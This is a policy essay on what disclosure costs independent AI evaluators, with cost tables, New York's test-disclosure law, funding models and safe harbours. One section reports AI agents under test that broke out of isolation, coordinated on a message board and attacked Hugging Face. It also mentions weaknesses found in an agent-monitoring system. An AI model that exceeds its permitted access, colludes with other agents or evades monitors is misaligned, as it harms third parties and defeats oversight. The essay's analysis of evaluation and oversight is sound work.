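Evaluators could ask developers to accept a narrower right of review, modelled on the Illinois rule for redactions. The developer could remove only a few defined kinds of information, and the published report would show where and why. OpenAI had a much wider right over the outside report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face and could remove anything that wasn't already public. Under the narrower rule, a developer could still withhold the design of a safety filter, but it would have no grounds for removing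 the number of test inputs, the method of choosing them or the failure rate.

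## What disclosure costs evaluators, and who pays

Most of the work of disclosure falls to the evaluator, which has to write and check test items, replace those that become public, record how it chose the items, remove hazardous details, answer the developer's objections and deal with any legal threats. A large auditing firm can give these jobs to different departments, but in a small non-profit they take time away from running tests.

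### What each part of the work costs

Evaluators discard many of the test items that people write. Scale AI's researchers collected about 1.75 arithmetic problems for each one they kept. Harder items cost far more. Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt one of METR's 16-hour tasks would cost $4,800, not including the cost of building the task.

Disclosure adds to what an evaluator already spends. The evaluator has to replace whatever it releases, and it also takes on several smaller costs. Documentation is fairly cheap if the evaluator keeps records as it works, since its software can log settings and answers automatically. It gets expensive when someone has to work out months later why a colleague dropped 40 questions. Redaction needs a specialist who can tell which details are dangerous. To answer a developer's objections fairly, the evaluator has to recheck passes as well as failures.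 If two advisers each spend ten minutes on each of 200 answers, that takes about 67 hours in total.

Legal costs are the hardest to estimate, because most evaluators will pay nothing but an unlucky one could face a bill larger than its annual budget. An evaluator might breach a confidentiality agreement by publishing too much, or a company's terms of use by trying to bypass its safeguards.

Secrecy also costs money, because an evaluator that holds hidden tasks and developers' secrets has to pay for security that a fully open one doesn't need. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

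Most published figures cover whole projects rather than individual costs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, which is running a six-month task force to test whether AI models manipulate people. It also describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for manipulation tests that the EU's AI Office can use. Neither figure separates the cost of disclosure from the project's other costs.

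### How the yearly cost rises with the share released

Suppose the evaluator of the benefits chatbot pays $120 for each draft question, which covers two hours of advisers' time. If it keeps the same share of drafts as Scale AI's researchers did, each usable question costs about $210. It also spends $30,000 a year on documentation, redaction and handling objections, regardless of how much it releases. Its pool has 960 questions, and it replaces every question it publishes.

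| Share of the pool released each year | Questions to replace | Cost of replacing them | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 10% | 96 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 25% | 240 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | 480 | $101,000 | $131,000 |
| 100% | 960 | $202,000 | $232,000 |

Replacing questions becomes the larger cost only when the evaluator releases more than about 15% of its pool. Publishing three example questions, as in the sample record, would cost about $630, so an evaluator with questions this cheap can't easily cite cost as a reason for showing none.

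Long tasks for AI agents are expensive to replace. If an evaluator had 100 tasks that each cost $4,800 to replace, releasing 10% would cost $48,000 a year and releasing all of them would cost $480,000. A rule requiring every evaluator to publish the same share of its items would be most expensive for those with the most realistic tests.

The 0% row also understates the cost for an evaluator that tests through an API. Each test of the chatbot sends 200 questions to the developer's servers. If the evaluator doesn't trust the developer's promise not to log them, it has to replace them anyway, at a cost of $42,000. Publishing the questions would then add little to its costs, though it would also let rival developers see them.

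### New York's law on admission tests

New York State imposed a similar burden on testing companies with a 1979 law that took effect in January 1980. Companies that ran college and graduate admission tests had to file the scored questions and correct answers with the state after they sent out results. A student could ask for both, along with a copy of their own answers. The companies also had to file their research on the tests. They could keep unscored questions secret, which let them reuse some questions to compare one version of a test with the next.

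The companies predicted that they would run short of good questions, charge higher fees and hold fewer tests, and some threatened to leave the state. Students in New York did have fewer dates for some exams than students elsewhere. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued, arguing that the law violated its copyright in the questions on the medical school admission test. A federal court stopped the state from enforcing the law against that exam during the case, which lasted more than a decade. But the SAT stayed in New York, and the College Board began to release questions to students in other states too.

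Students also found mistakes. In 1981, the makers of the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, raised the scores of about 240,000 students after Daniel Lowen, a high school student in Florida, showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong. The question asked how many faces a solid made by joining two pyramids would have. The official answer was seven, but the right answer was five.

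The law is an encouraging precedent for disclosure, but AI evaluators would find the same duty harder to afford. Replacing all 200 questions on a test at $210 each costs $42,000, which adds 42 cents to each student's fee if 100,000 students take it. An AI evaluator may give the same test to only one developer, which would have to pay the full amount. Most students also take an admission test only once or twice, while a developer returns with a new model every few months and can train it on everything the evaluator has released. The exemption for unscored questions would suit AI evaluators better. An evaluator could publish the questions behind a score and keep a smaller hidden set for comparing models over time.

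### What evaluators could afford in 2026

Some evaluators now have substantial funds. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The $71 million isn't an annual budget and may be spread over several years.

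METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens for running companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Most evaluators have much less money. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they test. Donations have filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and small to support the field.

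Developers are also creating more paid work for outsiders. Anthropic has brought in Accenture, and OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors in October, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should add to demand. A consulting firm can spread the cost of lawyers, report templates and secure storage over many clients, but it may also want to sell those clients other services. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

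### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it examines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's reporting law didn't apply, because it covers only a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI didn't have to give outside evaluators access, which put it in a strong position to negotiate the terms.

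METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
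3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. These were serious omissions by METR's standards, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such investigations to focus on the agents' underlying motives and on how training and deployment had produced them.

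#### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI also supplied the records, and its first selection was too narrow. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search tends to miss agents that helped plan the attack but took no part in it. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had searched for any agent that used the message board where the agents coordinated.

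The researchers then checked the new set themselves by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any evaluator that has to accept a developer's selection of records can use the same check if it has a second source to compare them with.

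The researchers couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the incident, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. They also had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, to analyse it. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

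This analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits. Three people worked on it for six days, so each person-day used about $22,000 of computing. The credits were worth twice Apart Research's grant for six months of work. METR could perhaps have paid for them itself, but most small evaluators could not.

#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed that the report could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general, but kept the right to redact any other information that wasn't already public. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked the important redactions in the text and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's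 conclusions.

METR's report appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One reader argued against calling it independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse METR access next time. Others thought it was much better than relying on OpenAI's account alone.

The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. The narrow terms probably limited which questions the researchers could answer more than they softened the answers. But METR says its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by the conclusions.

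### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relationship with METR came up again in October 2026, after the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak blamed their firing on their contact with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too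 much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their public letter. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations weren't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

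The public accounts don't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers deny some of the allegations but can't prove that the company had another motive.

Evaluators could lose information even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The Hugging Face investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and other employees may now hesitate to answer similar questions. A developer could reduce that risk by giving staff written rules on what they may tell a particular evaluator and keeping a record of what they share. Both would take little effort, and the record would also help the company prove a real breach.

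The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI had not cut off all cooperation by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had found several new weaknesses in the system. Some or all of that work may have happened before the dismissals, so it is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI will keep cooperating.

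### Whether heavy duties favour large firms

Critics can argue that strict disclosure rules would drive out the evaluators most willing to embarrass a developer. They are right up to a point, because a fixed cost of $30,000 a year is 15% of a $200,000 grant but only 0.04% of $71 million. A large firm would barely notice the cost, while a small group might have to give up one of its tests.

Losing small evaluators could do real harm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) points out that NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers' *Gender Shades* audit, and then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. More recently, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass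 violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

But a critical evaluator also has the most to gain from good records. A developer that dislikes a finding will look for mistakes in it, and a small group can't rely on its reputation to persuade readers. The available evidence doesn't suggest that a lack of resources is the main obstacle to disclosure. When Staufer and colleagues scored published reports, developers' reports did slightly worse than outside evaluators' reports, even though developers have far more money.

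The cost of disclosure also depends heavily on how clearly the rules define an evaluator's duties. Raji and colleagues warn that unclear standards lead to unfocused, expensive audits. An evaluator needs an hour to state the size of its pool and how it drew the sample, but it may need a lawyer to work out what "demonstrate appropriate methodology" means. Even rules that look light give large firms an advantage if they are vague.

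### Ways to share the burden

#### Scaling duties to the stakes

A regulator could ask less of an evaluator when less depends on the result, as ISED recommends. This would help students and hobbyists, but not a small group that discovers something serious, because a lot depends on that result no matter who found it. The regulator could require such a group to publish only a short record at first, covering the claim, the source of the items, how they were selected and any conflicts of interest. The group would have to provide full documentation only if someone planned to act on the finding, and that person or organization could pay for it.

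#### Shared templates

A common template saves evaluators from deciding what to report and helps readers notice what is missing. It doesn't save them the work of validating items or answering objections, which costs more than deciding what to report. Templates are therefore worth having but won't do much to close the gap between small and large evaluators.

#### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculated would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, based on 2025 spending. At $4,800 a task, even $10 million would pay for timing people on about 2,000 tasks of 16 hours each, if the fund could find enough skilled people. METR's suite has only five tasks of at least 16 hours.

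The fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, since no evaluator would have to please a particular client to get paid. It would also rotate evaluators between companies and give them a protected way to report interference. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring evaluators to have a track record, which could exclude newcomers. They also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, companies could stop paying whenever the fund chose an evaluator they disliked.

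Money also doesn't guarantee evaluators access. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but still had to accept the company's limits on time, questions and publication. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. A pooled fund for AI would need to come with a similar right of access.

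#### Public item banks

Several evaluators could share one pool of hidden items and split the cost of maintaining it. If ten of them shared the benefits pool and released a quarter of it each year, each would pay about $5,000 for replacements instead of the $50,000 it would pay alone.

A shared question bank saves less than it seems to when evaluators all test the same developer's models through an API. One test with 200 random questions exposes about 21% of the bank to the developer, but ten such tests would expose about 90%. To keep exposure at 21% after ten tests, the bank would need about 8,700 questions, nine times as many, which would remove most of the saving. A shared bank makes more sense if a public body runs the tests on its own computers, as NIST does. Even then, a flaw in the bank would affect every evaluator's results.

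#### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's policy, not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop called for this protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, said existing protections cover people who look for security flaws in software. He wanted the law to explicitly cover tests for other problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

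At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that software security has settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that AI has no equivalent. A safe harbour needs such rules, because evaluators can't show that they acted responsibly if nobody has agreed on what that involves. For example, the rules could require evaluators to report a working jailbreak privately and wait 90 days before publishing a general description.

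Safe harbours would help small evaluators most, since they can least afford a lawsuit, and would cost the public almost nothing. Safe harbours would do little for an evaluator that needs access before release, because a developer can decline to invite it back. A safe harbour for outsiders also wouldn't protect the developer's own employees when they talk to an evaluator. Those employees would need separate protection against retaliation, with an exception for anyone who actually leaks trade secrets.
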